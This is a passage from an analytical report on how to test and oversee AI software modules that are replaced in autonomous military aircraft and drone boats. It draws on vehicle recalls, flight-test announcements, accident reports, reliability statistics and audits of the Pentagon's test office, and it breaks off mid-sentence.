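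Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this effect in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. Their participants played a factory-line game where they could accept an AI's advice about whether a product was defective or do the work themselves. With practice, they learned when the AI tended to be wrong. Partway through, the researchers switched to a more accurate AI. The teams improved when the new AI was still right wherever the old one had been right, but did worse when it made mistakes in new places.

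Bansal and colleagues measured compatibility as the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. In the example with 1,000 scenarios, this is 900 out of 920, or 97.8%. They proposed training new versions to minimise

L + λD

where L is the usual penalty for errors, D is an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right, and λ sets how much the extra penalty counts. A larger λ gives fewer negative flips but usually costs some accuracy. For a weapon, choosing λ means deciding how many known failures to leave unfixed in order to avoid one new failure, and a vendor shouldn't make that decision alone.

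People may not change how they use an AI just because it looks different after an update. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) varied how much an AI's explanations changed when its model was updated. In two experiments, members of the public used the AI for simple tasks. The changes could affect how much participants said they trusted the AI, but not how often they followed its advice. Trained crews might adapt faster if someone showed them where the new module fails, but testers would first have to find the negative flips.

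### Updates that led to car recalls

Self-driving software provides some of the best-documented cases of an update introducing a fault, because US carmakers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. In October 2021, Tesla released version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving Beta, which steers and brakes under a driver's supervision. After the update, some cars gave false collision warnings, and some braked hard.

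In its recall report, Tesla traced the fault to a loss of communication between two chips, which made the neural networks that process video run less regularly than expected. The networks then calculated wrong speeds for nearby vehicles, and the emergency braking system reacted to those speeds. Tesla restored the previous version for affected drivers, released a corrected one within days and recalled 11,704 cars. It knew of no crashes or injuries.

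Tesla learned of the problem quickly because the faulty release affected thousands of cars, whose drivers noticed at once and complained. If an armed aircraft mistook a distant bus for a launcher, the mistake might not prompt any complaints.

In early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars over a feature it had deliberately added in an earlier update. Under certain conditions, the feature let cars roll through some junctions with stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. It worked as designed, so it would have passed a regression test against Tesla's own requirements. Similarly, if a vendor loosened its attack rule, a new planning module could follow the looser rule perfectly and pass a test against it.

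Other recalls are harder to classify. In 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in 300 cars after one wrongly predicted the movement of an articulated bus and ran into the back of it. A recall like this identifies a fault, but it doesn't show that an update was to blame, because an earlier version might have crashed too. Recalls also can't be used to calculate how often updates cause failures, because there is no public count of the updates that caused no trouble.

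### Changing the AI pilot in flight

The Air Force's most public tests of replaceable software involve two prototype Collaborative Combat Aircraft, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. The U.S. Air Force's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* (2026) announced that both had begun flying using the A-GRA interface, the first with mission autonomy software from Collins Aerospace and the second with software from Shield AI. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who manages the purchase of fighters and advanced aircraft, said this proved the service was "not locked into a single solution or a single vendor".

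The companies' announcements were about integration. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) described the YFQ-42A's first semi-autonomous mission, which used Collins' Sidekick software. Shield AI's *Hivemind Successfully Completes First CCA Flight Test Aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A Aircraft* (2026) reported that Hivemind had completed every test point "required to demonstrate full integration". A test point is a planned manoeuvre or condition with a result that testers check. The Air Force's statement includes no number of failures and no measure of how well Sidekick or Hivemind flew its mission.

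The YFQ-44A then changed its mission autonomy software in flight. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, Hivemind took control at a designated point and completed a series of tests. The aircraft then switched to Anduril's own program, Lattice, which completed the same test points before landing. The Air Force was not considering Lattice for the first batch of aircraft, so the flight demonstrated switching rather than comparing two candidates.

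The test was still close to the right design for finding negative flips, because two programs attempted the same tasks on the same aircraft in the same flight. Repeating it many times with harder tasks would produce a table like the one for the 1,000 scenarios. Neither Anduril nor the Air Force is known to have published such results.

Northrop Grumman has run a similar series of flights with Talon IQ, a test aircraft that can carry a pilot. In March 2026, Hivemind flew it through patrol and target engagement manoeuvres before Northrop's own software, Prism, took over again. Seapower's *Northrop Grumman’s Talon IQ Flies Shield AI’s Hivemind Software* (2026) reports the company's statement that Hivemind flew after a single day of testing with the flight hardware connected to a simulation. That day followed years of earlier work. The Aviationist (2026) reported that Hivemind had already flown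 on target drones, a helicopter and General Atomics' MQ-20, and Prism had already flown the test aircraft.

In April, on Talon IQ's eighth mission autonomy flight, Northrop changed smaller pieces of software. McDonald (2026), in *Northrop Grumman completes eighth mission autonomy test flight, proving mid-flight software swap*, reports that a test pilot took the aircraft to altitude and handed control to Northrop's Prism software, which then loaded skills from two other companies, Applied Intuition and Accelint. One skill was flying a combat air patrol. Applied Intuition (2026) described its software as running inside Prism, "unlike standalone autonomy swaps". Prism therefore stayed in place throughout, whereas the mission software on the YFQ-44A was itself replaced. Host software like Prism could limit the damage from a bad skill, but a weapons program that relied on it would still depend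 on one company for the most important part.

Northrop's release, in EDR Magazine's *Northrop Grumman’s Talon IQ swaps autonomy skills in flight* (2026), called the software swap flawless and reported "continuous operational performance", but gave no figures. Even the order of events is unclear, because the release says Applied Intuition's software flew before Accelint's, while McDonald's account of the company's briefing gives the reverse order.

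These flights show that one company's mission software can replace another's on the same aircraft within minutes. They provide little evidence about how often a replacement fails. Companies choose which flights to announce, and software that failed on one flight in 20 would still have a 66% chance of completing eight in a row without a failure. The published tests also cover manoeuvres but not whether the new software identifies targets as well as the old.

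Better data will matter more as these aircraft move towards service. The Air Force wants 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*). The Talon IQ tests are meant to inform the YFQ-48A. By early December the YFQ-42A had launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*).

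### The YFQ-42A crash

On April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off from an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was destroyed. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributed the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) pointed out that the YFQ-42A's autopilot is part of its flight autonomy, not the mission autonomy that Collins and Shield AI are developing. The crash is therefore not evidence that replacing mission software is dangerous.

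The YFQ-42 mishap weakens one argument for fast replacement. Supporters of A-GRA expect the flight software to keep the aircraft safe while the mission software changes, but in this case the flight software was at fault. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reported that the glitch came from a new, high-performance autopilot developed for the prototype. Until engineers can trust new flight software as much as an older design, like the one behind the Boeing 777's backup controller, a program has less reason to relax its tests of the mission software.

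General Atomics corrected the software and announced on May 21, 45 days after the crash, that the aircraft was flying again. Those 45 days included a safety review and a joint evaluation with the Air Force, neither of which is included in the hours an A-GRA swap is supposed to take. Helfrich defended the program's risk-taking in testing as "failing forward". This is a reasonable defence for a prototype flying over a desert, where a crash costs money but reveals a fault before the aircraft carries weapons in service.

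### Two accidents with Navy drone boats

In the summer of 2025, the US Navy had two accidents in California while testing uncrewed boats. For some of the boats, one company built the hull and another supplied the autonomy software, so the accidents seem at first to be evidence against modular design.

On June 23, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that a Navy spokesperson blamed an "inadvertent command" but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had sent it.

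Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives a fuller account, reprinted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). The vessel was a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), built by BlackSea Technologies and running autonomy software from L3Harris. A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly disabled the lock that kept the vessel out of autonomous mode. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company.

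In autonomous mode, the vessel was supposed to stay 80 metres from every other object, which it could not do while tied to another boat. This rule made sense at sea but may have caused the first lurch forward, much as a routine that suited Ariane 4 destroyed Ariane 5. The rule doesn't explain why the vessel later turned back towards the towboat, and Manson says the reasons for that are unclear. After the accident, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode more prominently. Both changes address human error, which could have occurred just as easily on a boat whose hull and software came from one company.

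In July, one drone boat stalled during another Navy test. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit the stalled one, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos and reported in August that the boats came from two competitors, BlackSea and Saronic. According to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025), this appeared to be the first high-profile accidental collision between two drone vessels.

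A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between systems on the boats and external autonomy software. Those breakdowns would be faults at a boundary between modules, which a modular design has to prevent. But the account comes from one unnamed person and doesn't separate the causes of the two accidents. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, according to two other people. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product, and the Pentagon didn't answer Reuters' questions about the causes.

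Neither accident is known to have followed a module replacement, so they are little evidence of how often replacements fail. But they show how quickly a software problem on an uncrewed vehicle can endanger people nearby. In the June accident, the towboat's captain had no way to take control of the vessel and was rescued only three minutes after its first lurch.

The June test also included GARCs running a second autonomy program, from Anduril. Testing two vendors' software on the same hull is a good way to compare failure rates, provided both programs do the same tasks in similar seas for enough hours. The Navy would need to record near misses and operator takeovers as well as accidents, and note whether each began with the boat, the autonomy software, the connection between them or an operator.

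## How much testing does a replacement need?

Announced flights and accident reports can't supply a new module's failure rate, so the program has to measure it. Rarer failures take more runs to measure. A run is one encounter, real or simulated, in which the aircraft decides whether to attack.

Suppose a module fails in a share p of runs. If the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough runs to bring that probability down to 5%:

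(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

Even a good module can fail this test. A module that fails in 1 run in 10,000, a tenth of the failure rate the second row allows, would still have about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 runs. Testers can allow one failure, but they then need about 4,740 runs for the same confidence.

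If the program replaces the module every 30 days and restarts the count each time, it needs about 100 runs a day to reach 2,995. A fleet that makes 50 real attacks a week makes about 214 in 30 days, far short of 2,995, and even if all of them went well, this would rule out only failure rates above 1.4%. In simulation, at ten minutes a run, 2,995 runs take about 500 hours on one computer or five hours on 100, so a limit of 1 in 1,000 is practical if the simulator is realistic enough.

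Testing can't confirm much lower failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Projecting from the improvement of one experimental program, they estimated that it would take 340,000 years to find the last bug that had to be fixed.

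That argument applies to functions such as flight control, where a failure can destroy an aircraft on any flight. Recognising launchers is less demanding, because no perception module comes close to one error in a billion. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), written at Britain's defence laboratory, similarly concludes that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one useful case, but probably not in every case.

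### Runs that repeat each other

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fight. Suppose testers simulate 2,995 runs over just 30 villages, and whether the module fails depends entirely on the village. They then have only 30 independent results, which rule out failure rates above about 9.5% rather than 0.1%, and more runs over the same villages would not lower that limit.

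Real cases lie somewhere in between, and testers rarely know where. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers limits that allow for doubt about whether tests are independent, but they support weaker claims.

### Combinations of versions

The example aircraft has four replaceable modules. If each exists in three versions, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible configurations, and 2,995 runs of each would take 242,595 runs. Nine configurations are enough to include every pair of versions:

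| Configuration | Perception | Tracking | Planning | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| F | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| G | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| H | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| I | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Choose any two columns, and all nine pairs of versions appear once. Testing these nine takes 26,955 runs.

The case for testing pairs of conditions comes from studies of real software faults by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two conditions cause most failures. For example, a two-condition fault might appear only when the altitude is zero and a volume is below 2.2. In a bulletin, NIST (2016) added that no failure known to its researchers had involved more than six conditions.

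Pairwise testing can miss a fault that needs three particular versions. Suppose perception version 2 is slow and leaves gaps between detections, tracking version 1 fills gaps by guessing where the object went, and planning version 1 accepts guessed positions. Together they could send a missile to a spot the target has already left, but any two of them are harmless when the third module is a different version. None of the nine configurations contains all three. The nine contain only 36 of the 108 possible sets of three versions, and covering all 108 takes 27 configurations.

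NIST's finding may also not apply to learned modules. A single condition, such as an altitude of zero, can trigger a conventional software failure, but a network's mistake about a bus can depend on thousands of pixels at once. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook also puts the possible combinations of weather, terrain, clutter, threats and friendly forces in the billions to trillions. Twelve factors with ten values each give a trillion combinations.

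A simple way for the program to limit the version combinations it must test is to have the whole fleet fly one configuration and change one module at a time. Each replacement then creates one new configuration to test. Restoring an old version can still produce an untested combination. For example, if crews restore perception version 2 after the planner has moved on to version 3, those two versions may never have been tested together.

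### Running both versions on the same scenarios

Testers often need to know whether the new version is better than the old one, not its exact failure rate. They can learn this from fewer runs if they test both versions in the same scenarios, because neither version can then look worse just by getting harder scenarios.

In the earlier example, both versions ran the same 1,000 scenarios, and the new module fixed 50 of the old one's failures and introduced 20 of its own. The estimated improvement is three percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.83 points. If testers had given each version its own 1,000 scenarios, the standard error would have been 1.1 points, and they would have needed about 1,750 scenarios per version to match the paired test's precision. Pairing saves more scenarios when the two versions' results differ less often. If the new module had fixed 30 failures and introduced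 none, testers would have needed more than 4,000 separate scenarios per version to match the precision of 1,000 shared ones.

Testers can save further effort by concentrating on the scenarios where the versions disagree, because only those affect this comparison. Suppose testers run both perception modules, with the same tracker and planner, on recordings of 100,000 encounters, and the decision to attack or hold fire differs in 1,000. Analysts work out the right decision for those 1,000 and find that the new module led to it in 800 and the old one in 200. The new module therefore causes 600 fewer errors across all 100,000 encounters, since both modules led to the same decision in the other 99,000.

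But the analysts don't know how many errors the two modules share. If they check 299 of the other encounters at random and find no error, the shared error rate could still be close to 1%, which would mean up to 990 wrong decisions. Any errors caused by a new kind of decoy that fools both modules would be among them.

Testers also need to record the type of each error. Two hundred missed launchers are a very different result from 200 attacks on buses. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) found that logs which count failures without separating false alarms from missed detections can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. The paper also points out that an intervention can hide whether it was needed. If a car brakes and nothing happens, that doesn't prove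 braking was necessary. Likewise, if the old module made the aircraft turn away, the recording can't show what would have happened had it stayed, so testers have to rerun that encounter in a simulator.

### Making rare events common

Some dangerous situations are rare even in 100,000 recordings. Rare-event simulation makes them occur more often, then corrects the results for the increased frequency.

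Say that a bus parked under netting appears in 1 encounter in 1,000, and the new module leads the aircraft to attack it 5% of the time. This causes one wrong attack in 20,000 encounters. Ordinary simulation would need about a million runs to produce 50 of these attacks. If testers instead put such a bus into half of 2,000 runs, they would get about 50 wrong attacks from 1,000 encounters with the bus. Since they made the situation 500 times more common than it is, each wrong attack counts as 1/500 of one:

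50 × 1/500 ÷ 2,000 = 1 in 20,000

This method, importance sampling, gives the right answer with far fewer runs, but only if the original figure of 1 in 1,000 is right. If the true figure is 1 in 100, the real rate of wrong attacks is 1 in 2,000, ten times the estimate. Related methods search for dangerous conditions automatically by moving each new batch of runs towards the conditions that caused problems in the last one. According to Salako and Muhammad, such methods usually depend on a validated simulation or detailed data, and they can't produce a type of vehicle or camouflage that the simulator doesn't contain.

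### Carrying confidence forward

Restarting the count with every replacement discards everything program officials knew before the test. Bayesian inference can use that knowledge by starting from a prior belief about the failure rate and updating it as results come in, but the answer may depend on details of the prior that nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs that officials can defend, then calculates the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those beliefs.

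Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, apply this to systems that enter service gradually. Their simplest version suits the example aircraft's weapon lock, which blocks attacks outside the search area. Suppose officials believe with probability P that the lock has no fault that could ever let such an attack through. If it does have one, the lock fails at some unknown rate q per attack. After n attacks without a failure, the probability of m more without one is

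[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] ÷ [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

Because nobody knows q, the method uses the value that makes this probability lowest. Bishop and colleagues calculated how much future use a clean record supports. Applied to a lock with 200 successful attacks behind it, their figures give:

| Prior belief that the lock has no fault | Further attacks with 95% confidence of no failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 |
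| 72% | 100 |
| 82% | 200 |
| 90% | 600 |
| 92% | 1,000 |
| 95% | 20,000 |

In the last row, almost all the confidence comes from the prior belief rather than the 200 attacks. The middle rows are more useful, because officials can allow a limited period of use and collect more evidence during it. But if the program doubles the fleet, the 600 attacks will take half as long.

This version of the method doesn't suit a perception module, because nobody believes that such a module never makes a mistake. Bishop and colleagues describe an extension for systems whose failure rate is probably very small but not zero. Even the extension would not suit a module that picks the wrong target in 3% of attacks. A single failure also removes all the confidence the method has built up. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that these pessimistic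 results move closer to those of ordinary Bayesian inference as officials justify more of their prior belief.

The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues therefore limit the calculation to the time between upgrades, unless developers can show convincingly that an upgrade doesn't reduce safety. A replacement elsewhere in the aircraft can break the assumption too. If a new planner proposes many more attacks near the edge of the search area, the lock has to handle harder cases than before, even though its code hasn't changed.

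### The belief that the new version is no worse

To carry evidence across a replacement, officials need a justified belief that the new version fails no more often than the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much this belief is worth. If the old version's failure rate is known to be a, and officials hold the belief with confidence c, the new version's expected failure rate is at most

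1 − (1 − a)c

For an old rate of 1 in 1,000, the same pessimistic reasoning gives these limits before testing and after 100 runs without a failure:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Highest expected failure rate before testing | After 100 runs without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 1.1% | 0.10% |
| 90% | 10.1% | 0.14% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.38% |

Before testing, a 10% doubt about the new version raises its expected failure rate a great deal, because it might fail every time. A hundred runs nearly rule that out. These figures are averages over what officials believe, not 95% limits, so they are weaker claims than those in the first table. They also assume the old version's failure rate is known exactly, which would itself take thousands of runs.

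An old test record counts for less when the old failure rate is uncertain. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) studied a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving. With 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 winter runs without a failure replaced only about 120 summer runs, and further winter runs added less and less. The car's software stayed the same, so the result applies better to the weapon lock with a new planner than to a new perception module. The paper leaves changes to the system itself for future work.

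Littlewood and colleagues also warn that treating the old version's record as the new version's starting point is too optimistic, even if the new version is certainly better. If the old version might have been terrible, a better one might still be mediocre, and a mediocre module can pass a short test that a terrible one would fail.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, compare several possible reasons for this belief. The strongest is that an independent safety monitor has been added to an unchanged system, since the new system can then fail only where the old one did, apart from faults the monitor itself introduces. Fixing a known bug is a weaker reason, because fixes sometimes add new bugs. Building a replacement to the same specification by better methods is weaker still. Better methods produce better software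 on average, but this replacement may be worse than its methods usually produce, or the old version may have been better than its methods usually produced.

Another vendor's perception module belongs in that last group at best, since it may not fail in the same cases as the old module. Littlewood and colleagues add that a component that is more reliable according to its specification can still make the system less reliable if the specification leaves out something the system needs. The overconfident module, which passes its conformance test, is an example.

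A paired test could support the missing belief that the new vendor's module is no worse than the old one. If the new module does better in 50 scenarios and worse in 20, officials have good reason to hold that belief for similar scenarios. They shouldn't then count the same runs again as evidence that the new module rarely fails.

### Validating the simulator

Nearly all these savings depend on simulation. The Pentagon's Instruction 5000.61 covers three steps for approving a simulator. Verification checks that developers built it as designed, validation checks that it matches the real world closely enough for its purpose, and accreditation is an official's decision to accept it for that purpose. The September 2025 guidebook recommends that the government own the simulator, that the simulator run the aircraft's actual software where practical, and that testers compare its results with those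 of physical tests. The comparison should cover the spread of results as well as the average. When a live test contradicts the simulator, testers should find the flaw, correct it and rerun the affected simulations. According to the guidebook, simulation complements live testing but does not replace it.

Testers can't make enough live flights to confirm a low failure rate directly. If the simulator predicts failures in 1% of runs, 30 live flights without a failure are consistent with that prediction, but there would also be a 21% chance of seeing no failures if the real rate were 5%. Testers learn more by comparing simulated and live results for things they can measure on every flight, such as the distance at which the module first detects a launcher, the error in its estimate of the launcher's position, and the scores it gives to buses. The simulator is too lenient if 1% of simulated buses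 score above 0.90 but 4% of real ones do.

Sensors are hard to simulate because a perception module can react to details that people ignore. Simulated images may leave out lens glare, vibration, dust on the camera or noise from a cheap sensor. In infrared, a vehicle's appearance depends on how long its engine has run and how long it has been in the sun. The guidebook warns that matching simulated to real sensor data means trading accuracy against cost and computing power, and that some autonomy software can't run faster than real time without losing realism. Popular simulation engines also handle rotation differently from one another, which causes problems when testers connect them.

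In the 2026 car study by Zhu and colleagues, correcting for a new car's cameras doubled one detector's accuracy score, so a simulator with a similar camera error could badly misjudge a module. Models of the aircraft can also be wrong, and such an error caused the X-62A to slightly exceed its load limits in tests of its safety filter.

A simulator's errors may also favour one vendor. If a new module was trained partly on images made by the testers' simulation software, it could perform better in simulation than in flight, while the old module, trained on real images, would not. A paired test would then show an improvement that doesn't exist. The program therefore can't assume that a simulator validated with one perception module is accurate for another, and needs to compare simulated results with at least some live tests of each module.

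### When the opponent changes the scenarios

Even with a perfect simulator, testers must choose which situations to simulate, and an opponent can later change the situations the weapon encounters. Suppose a module leads to a wrong attack in 10% of encounters with a bus under netting and in no others. If such buses make up 1 in 500 test runs, the overall failure rate is 1 in 5,000, and the module has about a 55% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. If the opponent then parks enough buses under netting that they make up half of all encounters, the same module's failure rate rises to 5%, which is 250 times the rate in testing.

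The overall failure rate is the average of the rates for each type of situation, weighted by how often each type occurs. Testers can protect the result by measuring each type separately. If the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 for every type, the overall rate is too, however the opponent mixes them. With ten types, being 95% confident that all ten rates are below that limit takes 5,296 runs of each type without a failure, or about 53,000 runs in total.

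A less demanding option is to test with a larger share of difficult types than the aircraft is likely to meet. Salako and colleagues show that the measured failure rate is then at least as high as the real one, as long as testers have correctly identified which types are difficult. An opponent will try to make the supposedly easy types difficult, and can test disguises on captured or copied detectors until one works.

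Neither option covers a type that is missing from the tests. If the opponent invents an eleventh type, the 53,000 runs give no upper bound on how often the module will fail against it. The program can at least watch for new types by measuring what share of the objects the aircraft meets look unlike anything in the test set. When that share rises, commanders can require an operator to approve each attack until testers have added the new type.

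## Who is able to check a replacement?

Someone has to choose the test scenarios, decide whether the simulator is realistic enough and judge whether a retrained module is still within its approval. Limited retesting, full review, a fixed safety boundary and a pre-approved update plan all need people who are skilled enough to make these decisions and independent enough to object. In the United States, the office that Congress created for this purpose has lost most of its staff since 2025.

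### Cuts to the operational test office

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the operational test director's office to shrink to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military personnel. Counts of its earlier size differ. A defense official told DefenseScoop that 94 people worked there, 82 of them civilians. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 126 authorized civilian positions. The office had filled 106 of those, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

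GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives a breakdown that accounts for 89 of the 126 positions:

| Civilian positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
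| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office also cut its list of programs under oversight, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programs had finished testing, ended or merged with others, and the office decided that some no longer needed oversight. The workload per position still grew. The four warfare areas had 62 positions for 265 programs before the cut, or about four programs per position, and 28 positions for the remaining 173 in January 2026, or about six.

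Hegseth's stated reason was that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, as Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported. He estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) mentions gaps in electronic warfare, which covers jamming. Those gaps would matter for a new navigation module in the example aircraft.

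The order also stopped a support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, which manages the Pentagon's raw test data. The office's staff lost access to the data for about two months.

Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging". In an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), members of both armed services committees asked Hegseth to reverse them. They also complained that the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31. GAO did not confirm any case in which the cuts led to a weapon reaching troops with an undetected fault, but with fewer evaluators, such a fault is also less likely to be found.

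Under Directive 3000.09, the director of this office oversees the standards for testing changes after the initial operational test, and sets standards for the data that programs collect after fielding. When a new planner changes how the aircraft moves between states, the whole system is retested only "as directed" by the director. If nobody in the office has time to study the planner, the director may never order that test. The service would still have to test the change, but it could choose a much smaller test.

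### Oversight returns to the services

The Department of War defends the cuts in its Acquisition Transformation Strategy of November 2025, which promises fewer "bureaucratic test managers" and more "actual testers". It says the reorganization returned the director's office to its statutory role and gave oversight of most programs back to the military departments, so that central oversight could focus on the most critical ones. This argument is reasonable for routine updates, because service testers know their own aircraft and a second review in Washington could take longer than the retraining.

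Finding an independent checker is difficult. Under the strategy, technical experts answer to program leaders and are expected to help reduce the testing needed for certification. The strategy also proposes bonuses for managers who take risks that succeed. An engineer who wanted six more weeks of tests on a perception module would therefore have to ask a manager whose portfolio the Pentagon judges mainly on speed. The strategy also calls for more "self and third-party certifications for mature vendors", but a vendor has the strongest reason to pass its own module, even though it knows that module best.

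Some programs may avoid the central office. The "middle tier of acquisition" is a fast route for programs that aim to finish a prototype or field a system within five years. In February 2026, the office's list included only 15 of about 110 such programs. Staff told GAO they feared the services could use this route to avoid certain operational tests, and GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of these programs.

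The services also don't have to accept each other's results. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) describes how a maintenance model certified by the Air Force would have to go through Navy certification from scratch. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, proposes a joint board with three levels of review: 72 hours for office software, 15 days for tools that support missions, and a full assurance case for autonomous weapons and targeting. The example aircraft's perception module would need the full assurance case, so the board would save little time on a first approval, but it could save time when a second service wanted the same module. However, repeated testing also gives a second team a chance to find problems the first one missed.

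The Department of Defense published its advisory guidebook on autonomous systems four months after the cuts, but Military Times reported that the reorganization eliminated the test office's directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. That leaves fewer people to write the procedures for reinforcement learning and generative AI that the office's 2024 manual postponed.

A GAO audit of December 2025 found that the Pentagon's test policies for weapons in general did not consistently call for involving testers early or for repeated rounds of testing. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. It had carried out none of them by August 2026, according to the letter to Hegseth. Congress has separately ordered a team from several Pentagon offices to write standards and test procedures for AI models. Courtney gives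 the deadline as June 2027.

### What auditors found about modular design

GAO's January 2025 audit of modular open systems, *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, examined 20 programs, 14 of which reported using the approach to at least some extent. None of the 20 had formally compared its costs and benefits. Most of the 14 also left required elements out of their planning documents, such as which parts they would design as replaceable modules. Only four programs specified a minimum set of major components when they asked companies for proposals.

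The evidence of savings was thin. Army aviation officials had a consultant's analysis that generally supported savings, but nobody had validated it. The Air Force supplied an analysis from a graduate program. Pentagon cost analysts cited savings from upgrades to the P-8A patrol aircraft and to submarine combat systems, so the benefits may well be real. But a program can't use this evidence to calculate whether the savings on upgrades would pay for the extra testing that frequent replacement needs.

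The Air Force estimated that a modular design for the B-52 bomber's new radar would cost $40–60 million, and abandoned the idea partly for that reason. It had decided to use an existing radar, which engineers would have had to modify and test again to make it modular.

The Pentagon accepted all 14 of GAO's recommendations. By August 2026, GAO had closed three, all about guidance. In June a Pentagon representative told GAO that the department was not developing a way to estimate the costs of modular design. The department also planned to stop setting modular design requirements in policy and rely instead on a clear expectation from its leaders and on specialists who would shape each design. The statute would still apply, but auditors would have fewer written requirements to check programs against.

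Specialists may be hard to find. The Air Force's materiel command asked for money to hire experts in modular design, but the Pentagon left it out of the budget request. Officials in the research and engineering office told GAO they did not have the staff to review individual programs.

Most programs in GAO's 2025 annual assessment reported using the modular approach, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2023) found that programs did not consistently verify that their modular designs worked as intended. None of these audits examined whether a weapon remained safe after a program replaced an AI module.

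### What a tester needs from a vendor

Interface rights can affect who is able to upgrade a weapon later. The Navy and the Air Force each have a missile derived from the same older design. The Navy's program did not buy the data rights it needed for a modular design, so GAO expects that upgrades may take longer and attract fewer vendors. Air Force leaders insisted on those rights, at extra cost, so that other companies could build replacement parts later.

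Such rights tell a company how to connect a part. They say much less about how well a learned module works:

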